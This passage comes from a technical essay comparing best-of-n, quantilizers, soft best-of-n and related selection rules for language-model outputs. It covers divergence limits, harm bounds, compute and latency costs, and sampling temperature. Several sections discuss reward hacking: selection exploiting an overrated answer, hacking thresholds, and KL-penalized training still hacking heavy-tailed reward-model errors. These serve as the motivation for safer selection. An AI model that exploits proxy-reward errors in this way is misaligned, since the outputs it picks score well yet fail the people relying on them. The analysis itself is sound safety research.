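If the limit is on the largest probability ratio, the best rule is a quantilizer, which raises the probability of the top-scoring answers by the full factor allowed. If the limit is on KL divergence, the marginal penalty for raising an answer's probability grows with the logarithm of its ratio. The best rule balances this penalty against the score, so the logarithm of the ratio rises linearly with the score, which gives the exponential tilt. If the limit is on chi-squared divergence, the marginal penalty grows in proportion to the ratio itself. The best rule is then chi-squared selection, in which the ratio rises linearly with the score and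 is zero below a cutoff.

Best-of-n is not optimal under any of these three limits, but its density is n·e^((n−1) ln u). Near the top of the scale, ln u is close to u − 1, so the density there is almost the same as an exponential tilt's. This is why best-of-16 and the tilt tie at equal KL. Khalaf and colleagues cite an earlier proof that best-of-n achieves a nearly optimal win rate for its KL divergence.

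Best-of-n is optimal when the number of candidates is held equal, since no rule choosing from the same set can beat it on proxy reward. Top-2-of-16 has a mean percentile of only 0.912. Soft best-of-16 with λ = 17 on percentiles reaches about 0.913, although the tilt it approximates reaches 0.941. Any gain in true reward that a mild rule shows at equal n must therefore come from avoiding scoring errors. Holding n equal also means the developer pays the same to generate answers, except under rules that draw more than once.

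A comment under the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* makes the same point about the theory. Taylor proved that quantilizers are optimal under one criterion, and best-of-n and reinforcement learning with a KL limit satisfy similar criteria.

The near-tie between best-of-n and the tilt also depends on judging by percentile. If raw scores are Gaussian and the goal is to raise their average, then at 1.84 nats a tilt of the raw scores raises it by 1.92 standard deviations, best-of-16 by 1.77 and the quantilizer by 1.52. But this tilt has a mean percentile of only 0.912, below the quantilizer's 0.920, because much of its reweighting separates very good scores from slightly better ones.

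Best-of-n can fall further behind a tilt when only a few answers are possible. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three answers that have probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The reference model's average reward is 0.086. Best-of-2 raises it to 0.145 with a KL divergence of 0.084 nats, but a tilt with the same KL divergence raises it to 0.174.

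### What a limit on the largest ratio guarantees

Let h(y) be some harm done by answer y that the proxy reward ignores, and suppose it is never negative. If p(y) is the reference model's probability and w(y) the factor by which the rule multiplies it, then

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_y p(y)\,w(y)\,h(y) \;\le\; w_{\max} \sum_y p(y)\,h(y).$$

The last sum is the reference model's expected harm. A quantilizer's largest ratio is 1/q, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference model's, which is the guarantee described earlier. If one in 10,000 of the reference model's answers leaks a password, at most 10 in 10,000 of a 0.1-quantilizer's answers will, even if the scorer gives high scores to answers that leak passwords.

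The inequality depends only on a quantilizer's largest probability ratio, so other rules have guarantees of the same kind. Best-of-16 has at most 16 times the reference model's expected harm. Top-k-of-n has at most n/k times as much, because each of the n draws has probability p(y) of being answer y, and the rule returns any one candidate with probability at most 1/k. Top-4-of-16 therefore exactly satisfies the same cap as a 0.25-quantilizer, though it only approximates the quantilizer's choice of answers. For soft best-of-n with rewards between 0 and 1, the cap is ne^λ/(e^λ + n − 1), which is 5.3 for n = 16 and λ = 2.

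A tilt on unbounded raw scores has no cap. In the Gaussian example the ratio grows without limit as the score rises.

A rule also cannot guarantee a limit on expected harm lower than its largest probability ratio times the reference model's expected harm. *When to use quantilization*, another forum post, restates Taylor's argument for this, which is that all of the harm might sit on the answer whose probability the rule raised most. The post also treats the choice of q as a trade-off between expected proxy reward and worst-case expected harm. If the proxy reward is measured in percentiles and k is the reference model's expected harm in the same units, the guaranteed value is 1 − q/2 − k/q. This is highest at q = √(2k), so the best q is 0.1 when k = 0.005, and once k reaches 0.5 it is best not to select at all.

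The guarantee is worth less when the possible harm is small. According to the post, if no answer can cause more than a fixed amount of harm, hard selection already guarantees at least its proxy reward minus that amount. Such a limit is more plausible for answers to maths problems than for the actions of an agent with access to a bank account.

The 1/q bound also weakens when a system selects repeatedly within one task. If an agent applies a 0.1-quantilizer to each of three successive steps, the probability of a particular three-step sequence can rise by a factor of 1,000, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer applied once to complete sequences would raise it by a factor of at most 10. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For separate prompts whose harms add up, the bound still holds for the total harm.

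### Why a KL limit can be too weak

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a rule can raise one rare answer enormously without using much of it. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer by 100 points, scores everything else correctly, and the reference model gives that answer with probability one in a million. The reward model's root-mean-square error over the reference model's answers is then only 0.1. The three limits from the ranking table allow very different amounts of damage:

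| Limit | Highest probability of the overrated answer | Average overrating of the selected answers |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 1.84 nats | 16.5% | 16.5 points |
| Chi-squared divergence of 7.26 | 0.27% | 0.27 points |
| Largest ratio of 16 | 0.0016% | 0.0016 points |

These are the worst distributions that each limit permits. Best-of-16 satisfies all three, so it would return the overrated answer at most 16 times in a million. A KL limit is dangerous with methods that can concentrate probability more sharply, such as a tilt on raw scores with a very large candidate pool, or further training. Khalaf and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that training with a KL penalty can still produce reward hacking when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

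A chi-squared limit does better because it works directly with average squared error, the measure that Huang and colleagues use for the reward model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error among selected answers is at most

$$\sqrt{1 + \chi^2} \times \text{root-mean-square error under the reference model}.$$

The first factor is 2.87 for best-of-16 and 2.50 for a 0.16-quantilizer. In the example above, the bound for best-of-16 is 0.287 points, and the worst case in the table is close to that.

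The corresponding bound for KL divergence holds only if every error lies within a fixed range. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows that if this range has width M, selection can change the average error by at most M√(KL/2). Aminian and colleagues give the same form of bound for the gain in true reward. Since the average can't change by more than M anyway, the bound adds no information once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats, which happens at n = 20 for best-of-n. At n = 16, it still allows a change of 96% of M.

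Wahi also gives a small example in which the method that stays closer to the reference model is more open to exploitation. Three answers are equally likely and equally good, but the proxy overrates the second. One method moves to probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a KL divergence of 0.280 nats, which makes the overrated answer less likely. Another moves only 0.013 nats from the reference model but raises the probability of the overrated answer to 0.40.

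The right measure to hold equal therefore depends on the concern. If the concern is a hidden harm that could be severe and might occur in any answer, the largest probability ratio is the measure that gives a guarantee. If it is a reward model with a known average squared error, chi-squared divergence limits how much that error can grow. KL divergence suits a more general concern with drift. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a small KL divergence as a sign that selection has largely preserved the reference model's capabilities. Researchers usually compare alignment methods by plotting reward against KL divergence, so it is useful for comparing a result with the literature, but at the selection strengths people use in practice it guarantees little about the worst case.

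### How closely practical rules follow the tilt

The exponential tilt is the benchmark at equal KL, but nobody can sample from it directly. Khalaf and colleagues propose *Best-of-Poisson* as a substitute:

1. Draw a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and add 1.
2. Generate that many candidates.
3. Return the one with the highest proxy reward.

The added 1 ensures that there is always at least one candidate. On the percentile scale, the density is (μu + 1)e^(μ(u−1)) and the mean percentile is 1 − 1/μ + (1 − e^(−μ))/μ². The average number of candidates and the largest ratio are both μ + 1. The KL divergence is

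$$\frac{e^{-\mu-1}\left(\mathrm{Ei}(\mu+1) - \mathrm{Ei}(1)\right)}{\mu} + \ln(\mu+1) - 1,$$

where Ei is the exponential integral, a standard function in numerical libraries.

Khalaf and colleagues report from numerical evaluation that the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 nats above that of a tilt with the same mean percentile. Their formula gives a smaller maximum, about 0.0007 nats, at μ near 3.4. Ordinary best-of-n is also close to the tilt, with an excess that peaks at about 0.023 nats at n = 3 and falls to 0.002 by n = 16. The practical advantage of Best-of-Poisson is that μ can take any positive value. Best-of-n jumps from 0 nats at n = 1 to 0.19 at n = 2 and 0.43 at n = 3, so it can't match a very mild rule exactly.

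*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between the tilt and soft best-of-n shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The bound of sinh²(λ/2)/n given earlier is a loose consequence of a sharper one in the same theorem:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{tilt} \,\|\, \text{soft best-of-}n) \le \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\chi^2}{n}\right),$$

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the tilt from the reference model. With percentiles as scores, χ² is 1.53 at λ = 5, so 15 candidates, instead of about 370, are enough to bring the bound below 0.1 nats. At λ = 17 it takes 72.

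The paper also claims, using right-or-wrong answers as an example, that the 1/n rate can't be improved, but this is wrong for a fixed λ. With p = 0.3 and λ = 2, the tilt returns a correct answer 76.0% of the time, compared with 73.1% for soft best-of-16 and about 75.4% for soft best-of-64. This difference in probability shrinks roughly as 1/n, and the KL divergence between two close distributions is proportional to the square of the difference, so it shrinks roughly as 1/n². The KL divergence falls from 0.0022 nats at n = 16 to about 0.0001 at n = 64, whereas the paper's expression gives 0.063 and 0.016.

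The faster rate helps only when n is large for the chosen λ. Soft best-of-16 at λ = 17 has a KL divergence from the reference model of about 1.5 nats, while the tilt's is 1.83. Plotting soft best-of-16 at 1.83 would make soft selection look less efficient than it is. The tilt's KL formula can be used safely for soft best-of-n only when the sharper bound is small. Otherwise the experimenter has to estimate the density of the selected answers' percentiles by resampling a large candidate pool.

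### Tied scores and likely answers

Many papers report ln n − (n − 1)/n as the KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the higher-scoring answer with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

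A right-or-wrong checker creates the same situation, because it gives all correct answers one score and all wrong answers another. If the rule breaks ties at random, selection changes only the total probability of each group. The KL divergence of best-of-n is then

$$(1 - s)\ln\frac{1 - s}{p} + s\,\ln\frac{s}{1 - p}, \qquad s = (1 - p)^n,$$

where p is the probability of a correct answer. At p = 0.3 and n = 16 this is 1.18 nats instead of 1.84. The largest ratio is 3.3 instead of 16. With ties counted as half a win, the chance of beating a fresh draw is 85% instead of 94%.

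Ties affect the other rules too. If 30% of answers are correct and tie for the top score, a quantilizer with q = 0.16 returns a random correct answer. Its KL divergence is then ln(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats, instead of the nominal 1.84, and any smaller q would give the same value. An experimenter who used the formulas to match it with best-of-16 would still match them fairly well, at 1.20 and 1.18 nats, but would plot both at 1.84. With q = 0.5, only 60% of the selected answers would be correct, and the KL divergence would be 0.19 nats instead of the nominal 0.69.

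Even without ties, the best-of-n formula fails when individual answers are likely enough to appear twice in a set. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. At n = 16, this bound stays below 0.05 nats only if no answer has a probability above about one in 10,000. That is usually true of long free-form answers but never of multiple-choice letters.

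For such cases Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only the reference model's probability ε for each returned answer:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\left(\ln n + (n-1)\ln(1-\varepsilon) - \frac{n-1}{n}\right) + \left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right)\ln\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

The experimenter averages this over many returned answers. The estimator never exceeds the old formula, and Beirami and colleagues conjecture, based on tens of thousands of random numerical trials, that its average is an upper bound on the true KL divergence. They assume that no two answers have the same score. When a checker grades long answers, many answers share a score but each ε is tiny, so the estimator wrongly gives 1.84 nats at n = 16. Replacing ε with the total probability of all answers tied with the returned one corrects the estimate, to 1.18 nats in the example with p = 0.3.

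### Averages over prompts and different reward scales

Published KL figures are usually averages over prompts, which can hide large differences between prompts even for best-of-n with a fixed n. Suppose a checker grades answers on a benchmark where half the prompts have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1. At n = 16, the KL divergence is 0.11 nats on the easy prompts and 1.42 nats on the hard ones, but the average is 0.76 nats.

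The problem is worse for soft selection because λ multiplies the raw score. If a prompt's scores follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, the tilt's KL divergence is λ²σ²/2. At λ = 1.92 it is 0.46 nats for σ = 0.5, 1.84 for σ = 1 and 7.37 for σ = 2. Two experiments with the same λ but different reward models may therefore apply very different amounts of selection, and so may two prompts in the same experiment.

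Matching the average KL divergence can still leave two selection rules far apart on individual prompts. Suppose half the prompts have σ = 0.5 and half have σ = 1.5. A tilt with λ = 1.71 then has an average divergence of 1.83 nats, about the same as best-of-16 with untied scores. Its divergence is 0.37 nats on the first half, less than best-of-3, and 3.29 nats on the second, as much as best-of-72. If the reward model has a hacking threshold near n = 20, best-of-16 stays below it on every prompt, while the supposedly milder tilt goes far past it on half of them.

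Khalaf and colleagues convert scores to percentiles before applying λ. If this is done separately for each prompt, every prompt gets the same KL divergence at a given λ, as with best-of-n. But percentiles discard the size of the score differences, so a prompt whose answers are all about equally good gets as much selection as one whose answers differ greatly. If a point of proxy reward means the same thing on every prompt, applying one λ to raw scores gains the most proxy reward for a given average KL divergence, because it selects hardest where the scores differ most. The extra proxy reward means better answers only if large score differences reflect real differences in quality. A comparison that uses raw scores should report the spread of KL divergence across prompts alongside the average.

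## Matching the sampling budget and the compute

Best-of-n, soft best-of-n and top-k-of-n selection all draw n candidates and score each one once. The final pick takes almost no computation, so at equal n the three rules use the same compute. Equal n no longer means equal compute when a rule draws twice, stops early, needs calibration or takes its candidates from a model that needs less compute. Even when the compute is equal, using the same n can put a quantile rule at a disadvantage, because a small set of candidates gives a poor estimate of its cutoff.

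### What to count

| Rule | Candidates per answer | Reward-model calls | Extra one-off cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, soft best-of-n, top-k-of-n | n | n | None beyond choosing settings |
| Quantilizer with a known cutoff | 1/q on average | 1/q on average | Estimating the cutoff for each prompt |
| Chi-squared selection as published | N + 1 to 2N + 1 | N + 1 to 2N | None beyond choosing β |

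In the earlier five-answer example, the published chi-squared procedure draws 7.8 candidates on average and 11 at worst. Comparing it with best-of-5 therefore gives the chi-squared procedure over 50% more candidates on average.

Some methods also need likelihood evaluations, in which a model computes the probability of an existing answer. None of the rules in the table uses them. The KL estimator of Beirami and colleagues does, but this adds compute only to the experiment, not to the deployed system.

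We can compare the compute used for generation and scoring by counting tokens and model parameters. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses the standard estimate that a model with P parameters performs about 2P floating-point operations (FLOPs) for each token it reads or writes. One of its experiments pairs a 3-billion-parameter generator with a 7-billion-parameter scorer. With a 100-token prompt and 500-token answers, best-of-16 with these models would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, 73% of them for scoring. That is 51 times the compute needed for one unselected answer, and enough to generate about 60 unscored answers. Scoring takes far less compute in some other systems. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) reports that scoring 32 solutions took 2.0% of the compute used to generate them. The scorer's size doesn't affect a comparison of hard and soft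 selection at equal n, but it does affect any comparison with a single sample or with majority voting, which needs no scorer.

Total tokens can still be a poor measure of cost. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 mini at $0.75 per million input tokens, $0.075 for cached input and $4.50 for output. On one benchmark, its method used 14 times as many tokens as a direct grading call but cost only 9 times as much, because a larger share of its tokens were input.

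The average number of candidates can also mislead if a rule draws more on some prompts than on others. Suppose half the prompts have 200-token answers and need 4 draws, and the other half have 1,000-token answers and need 28. The averages across prompts are 16 draws and 600 tokens per answer. Multiplying them gives 9,600 tokens per prompt, but the true average is 14,400.

One-off compute should be divided by the number of answers that benefit from it. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) plot error against inference FLOPs and state that the plot leaves out about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs of preference training for one baseline. An 8-billion-parameter model would use the same compute to generate about two million 500-token answers, so the omission matters a great deal in a small deployment but very little in a large one.

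### Equal n and quantile rules

Top-k-of-n selection has a mean percentile of 1 − (k + 1)/(2(n + 1)). Top-4-of-16 reaches 0.853 and best-of-16 reaches 0.941. Best-of-6 would reach 0.857, slightly higher than top-4-of-16, with ten fewer candidates.

| Procedure | Average candidates | Largest probability ratio | Mean percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-4-of-16 | 16 | 4 | 0.853 |
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 16 | 0.941 |
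| Top-4-of-64 | 64 | 16 | 0.962 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/16, known cutoff | 16 | 16 | 0.969 |
| Best-of-31 | 31 | 31 | 0.969 |

Top-4-of-64 has the same cap on probability ratios as best-of-16 and a higher mean percentile, but it takes four times as many draws. A quantilizer with a known cutoff has a higher mean percentile than both. It draws until a candidate reaches the cutoff, which takes 16 draws on average when q = 1/16. Best-of-16 always takes 16 draws, so it wastes some on prompts where an early candidate is already excellent and stops too soon on prompts where none is.

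The same procedure appears in economics as the solution to a search problem. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each generation as opening a box that costs c and contains a random reward. If the searcher knows the reward distribution, the best policy is to stop at the first reward above a fixed cutoff, where the expected gain from one more draw equals c. When rewards are measured as percentiles from 0 to 1, the cutoff is 1 − √(2c), so the policy is a quantilizer with q = √(2c). A developer who wants another draw only if it raises the expected percentile by at least 0.002 should set q at about 1/16.

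A quantilizer with a known cutoff needs 8.5 draws on average to match the mean percentile of best-of-16. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) show in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* that no policy with the same average number of draws has a higher mean percentile.

Early stopping complicates the comparison between hard and mild selection. If hard selection may also stop early, the version that uses the fewest draws is the quantilizer, so the two rules are the same. A difference between best-of-16 and a quantilizer that averages 16 draws therefore reflects the fact that only the quantilizer can stop early, as well as any difference in how hard they select. With an exact checker, best-of-n can stop at the first correct answer without losing accuracy. At p = 0.3, best-of-16 then needs 3.3 draws on average for the same 99.7% accuracy. An experimenter who lets one rule stop early should let the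 other stop early too.

### Loss from the rule and loss from few samples

Top-4-of-16 has a mean percentile 0.088 lower than best-of-16. An exact quantilizer with q = 0.25 has a mean percentile of 0.875, so choosing from the top quarter accounts for 0.066 of the gap. The other 0.022 comes from estimating the top quarter from only 16 candidates. With n candidates, this second part is (1 − q)/(2(n + 1)), which roughly halves each time n doubles.

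The split can be very different when measured in true reward. In the earlier exact-checker example with p = 0.3, all of the loss from top-4-of-16 came from having few samples.

An experimenter can measure the two parts by resampling a stored pool at a fixed k/n, such as top-4-of-16, top-8-of-32 and top-16-of-64. The results approach the quantilizer's value as n grows. For soft selection, the experimenter raises n at a fixed λ instead. A developer can't tell from the result at n = 16 alone whether a different rule or more samples would fix the loss.

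### The price of a cutoff

The quantilizer's advantage in the table depends on already knowing the cutoff. Kalayci and colleagues compared median rewards across 100 prompts and found that reward models score different prompts in different ranges, so a single cutoff on raw scores will not work for every prompt.

The direct approach is to draw m answers to the prompt, set the cutoff at the j-th highest score, and then draw new answers until one beats it. On average, a fraction j/(m + 1) of all answers will beat the cutoff, and the second stage takes m/(j − 1) draws. With m = 63 and j = 4, the target is the top sixteenth, and the accepted answer's mean percentile is 0.969. The second stage averages 21 draws, rather than the 16 needed with a cutoff exactly at the top sixteenth, because a cutoff that is too high adds more draws than an equally large error in the other direction removes. If the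 cutoff is the highest score (j = 1), the expected number of draws is infinite.

Including calibration, the quantilizer needs 63 + 21 = 84 draws for one answer, far more than the 31 that best-of-n needs for the same mean percentile. If the system answers the same prompt repeatedly, the answers share the 63 calibration draws. The average per answer then falls below 31 at the seventh answer and reaches 27.3 at the tenth. Few users send the same prompt seven times, so in most applications the cutoff has to come from other prompts or from the first few candidates.

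Jacobson and colleagues used the scores of a first batch of candidates to estimate the percentile of the batch's best score, and corrected the estimate's bias using other prompts. With 15 candidates, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 5.3 percentile points. Always guessing the average, 15/16, would give an error of about 5.9 points, so the scores add little information. With 60 candidates, the error was 1.4 points, against about 1.6 for guessing. Larger batches give more precise estimates, but the decision then requires more precision too.

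This limits the savings. Jacobson and colleagues designed a policy that draws one batch and then decides whether to draw a second and how large to make it. At the reward of best-of-40, and with no charge for waiting time, the results were as follows:

| Policy | Draws saved against best-of-40 |
|---|---|
| One draw at a time, known percentiles | 48.75% |
| Two batches, known percentiles | 25.0% |
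| Two batches, estimated percentiles | 10.1% |

Allowing only two batches gives up about half of the possible saving, and not knowing the percentiles gives up more than half of the rest. The last figure also leaves out the offline work. In each test, Jacobson and colleagues fitted their predictor on 50 prompts with 960 scored answers each, or 48,000 answers. Saving about 4 draws per request would offset those answers after about 12,000 requests, though a smaller sample might have been enough for the fitting.

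Kalayci and colleagues report larger savings. Their policy draws one answer at a time, updates its cutoff after each, and reaches equal reward with 15 to 35% fewer generations. Both studies measured success by the reward model's own scores, so neither shows how early stopping affects true reward. Beyond the hacking threshold, a policy that needs fewer generations to find high-scoring answers also needs fewer to find bad ones.

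### Average and worst-case budgets

A best-of-16 system always draws 16 candidates, while a quantilizer with q = 1/16 draws 16 on average. Half of the quantilizer's requests finish within 11 draws, but one in twenty needs 47 or more, and one in a hundred needs 72 or more. Over a benchmark of 1,000 prompts, the total varies by only about 3%, so matching the average is reasonable for a batch job. Matching the average works poorly for a service that has to answer each user within a time limit.

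Most systems therefore need a cap on draws and a fallback for when no candidate reaches the cutoff. With q = 1/16 and a cap of 16, the fallback applies to 36% of requests. Drawing one more answer and returning it without selection would lower the mean percentile to 0.80. Returning the best candidate drawn keeps it at 0.938, nearly the same as best-of-16, with 10.3 draws on average. This fallback also preserves the quantilizer's guarantee, because no answer's probability rises by more than a factor of 10.3. With a cap of 64, the average is 15.7 draws and the mean percentile is 0.968.

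*Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) uses the same fallback when choosing the next step of a solution. It also limits the total number of rejections per solution, which bounds the worst case for the whole solution as well as for each step.

Randomizing the number of candidates helps only if that number depends on their scores. Best-of-Poisson fixes the number before generating any candidates. When it averages 16 candidates, its mean percentile is 0.938, slightly below that of best-of-16, and about 2% of prompts need 25 or more candidates.

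### Latency

Generating 16 candidates in parallel may take little longer than generating one, while a rule that waits for each score before drawing again can take 16 times as long. Counting candidates or total tokens misses this difference. *Mid-Harness* (2026) therefore reports both the total token count and a count that includes only the longest output in each parallel stage.

Jacobson and colleagues combine sampling and delay in a single number, the average number of generations plus γ times the average delay in seconds. At γ = 10, a second of waiting counts as much as ten generations. Their latency-aware policy times the first batch and is less likely to draw a second if the first was slow. They tested it on stored scores from 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set, with simulated delays.

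The savings depended mostly on how the server's delay changed with batch size. When delay didn't grow with batch size, the policy saved 0.5% relative to best-of-40 at γ = 10 and nothing at γ = 100, because a second batch would double the wait. When delay was proportional to batch size, the policy saved 14.0% at γ = 10 and 28.2% at γ = 100, while a version that ignored the measured delay saved 10.3% and 9.9%. These figures assume that the first batch's delay predicts the second's perfectly and that delays vary widely, both of which favour the method. Jacobson and colleagues have not yet tested it on a live server.

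### Candidates from a smaller model

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, apply soft best-of-n to drafts from a small model while aiming for the distribution of a large one. Their method selects at each step of a solution:

1. The small model drafts n versions of the next step.
2. The reward model scores each draft, and the large model computes its probability.
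3. A soft pick chooses among the drafts, using the score plus 1/λ times the logarithm of the large model's probability divided by the small model's.
4. If the chosen draft's adjusted score is at least 0.5, the method keeps it. Otherwise the large model generates n versions itself and soft best-of-n picks one.

The probability ratio in step 3 corrects for the drafts coming from a model other than the large one. As the number of drafts grows, the distribution of the picks approaches the exponential tilt of the large model's distribution.

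When a method samples from both a small and a large model, n alone doesn't describe how much compute it uses. In one test the small model had 1.7 billion parameters, the large one 14 billion and the reward model 7 billion. With n = 16, the method accepted 91.5% of the chosen drafts, so each step took on average 16 small-model drafts, 16 likelihood evaluations, 17.4 reward-model calls and 1.4 large-model candidates. Soft best-of-16 on the large model takes 16 large-model candidates and 16 reward-model calls.

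Whether the method saves anything, and how much, depends on the unit. It completed 51% more steps per second but needed more steps per problem (27.5 against 24.8), so the time per problem fell by about 26%. It probably uses more FLOPs, however. If steps are equally long, the 2P estimate gives about 29% more FLOPs per problem than soft best-of-16 on the large model. Computing an existing token's probability takes about as many operations as generating the token, but it is faster because the model can process all the tokens at once.

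Geuter and colleagues report that accuracy fell by only 3% in relative terms in this test, and on some benchmarks their method beat soft best-of-n on the large model. Their theory doesn't explain results at this n, because at the λ of 20 they used, their theorem would require more than 10¹⁸ drafts to guarantee a KL divergence of 0.1 nats from the tilt, even if the two models were identical. Comparing this method with best-of-n on the large model would mix the effect of soft selection with the effect of the drafts.

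### Drawing the frontier

An accuracy-against-compute frontier shows the best result each rule can achieve within each budget. An experimenter can draw one as follows:

1. Choose a unit of cost, such as tokens weighted by price, and a series of budgets that double each time.
2. List many settings for each rule, including small values of n, and measure the average cost of each with scoring and shared one-off costs included.
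3. At each budget, use the calibration set to find the rule's most accurate setting among all those that cost no more than the budget.
4. Measure that setting on the test prompts, and plot its accuracy against the budget.
5. Plot the same points against n, and report the 95th percentile of cost for any rule with a variable budget.

Step 3 matters most for hard selection. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) shows accuracy on GSM8K rising and then falling with n for three reference models. A developer with a large budget would use the n at the peak, so the frontier should stay flat beyond that point. Faria and Smith's summary table instead gives every method 1,024 samples, although their plots show that best-of-n had peaked at a smaller budget. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses the better practice in a related setting. Each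 of its points is the best result within a budget of input and output tokens summed over all stages.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) gives conditions under which best-of-n accuracy has a single peak as n grows. When they hold, an experimenter can stop raising n once accuracy falls. But average accuracy on a benchmark that mixes prompts with early and late peaks can have several peaks, so it is safer to test a few larger values of n as well.

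The earlier example, in which the correct answers are those between the 60th and 95th percentiles, gives these frontiers:

| Budget (average candidates) | Best-of-n | Top-k-of-n | Quantilizer, known cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 4 | 68.5% | 68.5% (k = 1) | 87.5% |
| 16 | 69.6% (n = 5) | 78.9% (k = 5) | 87.5% |
| 64 | 69.6% (n = 5) | about 84% | 87.5% |

With 4 candidates, the best top-k rule is best-of-4, so mild selection gives no gain. With 16, it gains 9.3 points over the best hard setting, and with 64, about 14. A comparison at a single budget could therefore show either a gain or none. The quantilizer reaches its maximum at q = 0.4, which takes only 2.5 draws on average, but its column leaves out the compute needed to find the cutoff.

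Top-k-of-n and soft best-of-n cannot fall below best-of-n on such a plot, apart from sampling error, because both include it as a special case. To measure how much accuracy mild selection loses, the experimenter has to exclude the greedy settings, for instance by allowing only settings whose largest probability ratio is 4 or less. Plotting a separate frontier for each cap on this ratio then shows how much the cap reduces accuracy and how much of that loss extra samples can recover.

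All the frontiers in one plot should use the same reference model, because if each selection rule had its own model, differences between the models would look like effects of the rules. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) trained versions of one model for different sampling budgets and tested them on competition maths problems. With one sample, the version trained for 64 samples solved 13.5% of problems, compared with 15.8% for ordinary training. But with 64 samples, it produced at least one correct answer on 67.6% of problems, compared with 59.8% for ordinary training.

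An experimenter can compare rules with variable sampling budgets on one plot by matching their average number of draws. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) does this for three stopping rules. It varies each rule's threshold, records the accuracy and average number of draws at every setting, and gives all three rules the same candidates in the same random orders. If a good candidate happens to come early, it comes early for every rule, so luck in the draw contributes less to the differences between them.

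## Drawing the candidates and putting error bars on the difference

Giving every rule the same candidates removes some of the luck from a comparison, but the experimenter still has to choose a sampling temperature. Hard and mild rules can work best at different temperatures, so the choice of temperature can affect the measured loss in capability from mild selection more than the choice of rule does.

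### Why the rules can favour different temperatures

Sampling at temperature T raises the model's next-token probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them. A higher temperature therefore gives more varied candidates, and usually more bad ones. Best-of-n still returns a good answer as long as one candidate is good and the scorer ranks it first. A mild rule often returns a middling candidate, so its results drop more when the typical candidate gets worse.

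Suppose half the prompts on a benchmark are fairly easy, half are hard, and an exact checker scores the answers. Sampling at a higher temperature lowers the chance that a candidate is correct from 60% to 35% on the easier prompts, but raises it from 1% to 5% on the harder ones.

| | Cooler sampling | Warmer sampling |
|---|---|---|
| One unselected sample | 30.5% | 20.0% |
| Top-8-of-16 | 49.6% | 39.4% |
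| Best-of-16 | 57.4% | 77.9% |

Warmer sampling raises best-of-16's score by about 20 points and lowers top-8-of-16's by about 10. Mild selection scores about 8 points lower than best-of-16 if both rules use cooler sampling, 39 lower if both use warmer sampling, and 28 lower if each uses the temperature at which it scores higher.

With an exact checker, this conflict comes entirely from averaging over prompts. On a single prompt, temperature affects each rule only through the chance that a candidate is correct. Every rule does better when that chance is higher, so the same temperature is best for all of them. In the example, best-of-16 loses little accuracy on the easier prompts, because 16 candidates almost always include a correct one even when each has only a 35% chance of being correct. That loss offsets very little of its gain on the harder prompts.

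With graded rewards, warmer sampling can help one rule and hurt another on the same prompt. Suppose quality follows a Gaussian distribution, the scores are exact, and warmer sampling lowers the mean by 0.75 but raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5. Best-of-16 gains 0.13 because its answers average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, while top-4-of-16 loses 0.15 because its answers average only 1.20 above. In general, if a rule's answers average k standard deviations above the mean, warmer sampling helps when the mean falls by less than k times the increase in standard deviation.

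### Measured effects of temperature

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew 1,024 answers per question at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2. They used four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and graded the answers against known solutions. Their main measure is the chance that at least one of K answers is correct, which equals the accuracy of best-of-K with an exact reward.

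For the 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature, but on a set of 30 competition problems, the chance that at least one of K answers was correct varied more between temperatures as K grew. A developer who tested only single samples could conclude that temperature doesn't matter and choose one that worsens best-of-n results.

Some of this variation may be luck. In one case study, the model solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts would still fail about 13.5% of the time. But Wu and colleagues ran a control that makes luck a less likely explanation for the overall pattern. Raising the number of attempts at temperature 0.7 from 1,024 to 13,312 solved no further problems by valid reasoning, while spreading about as many attempts across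 temperatures solved two more of the 30.

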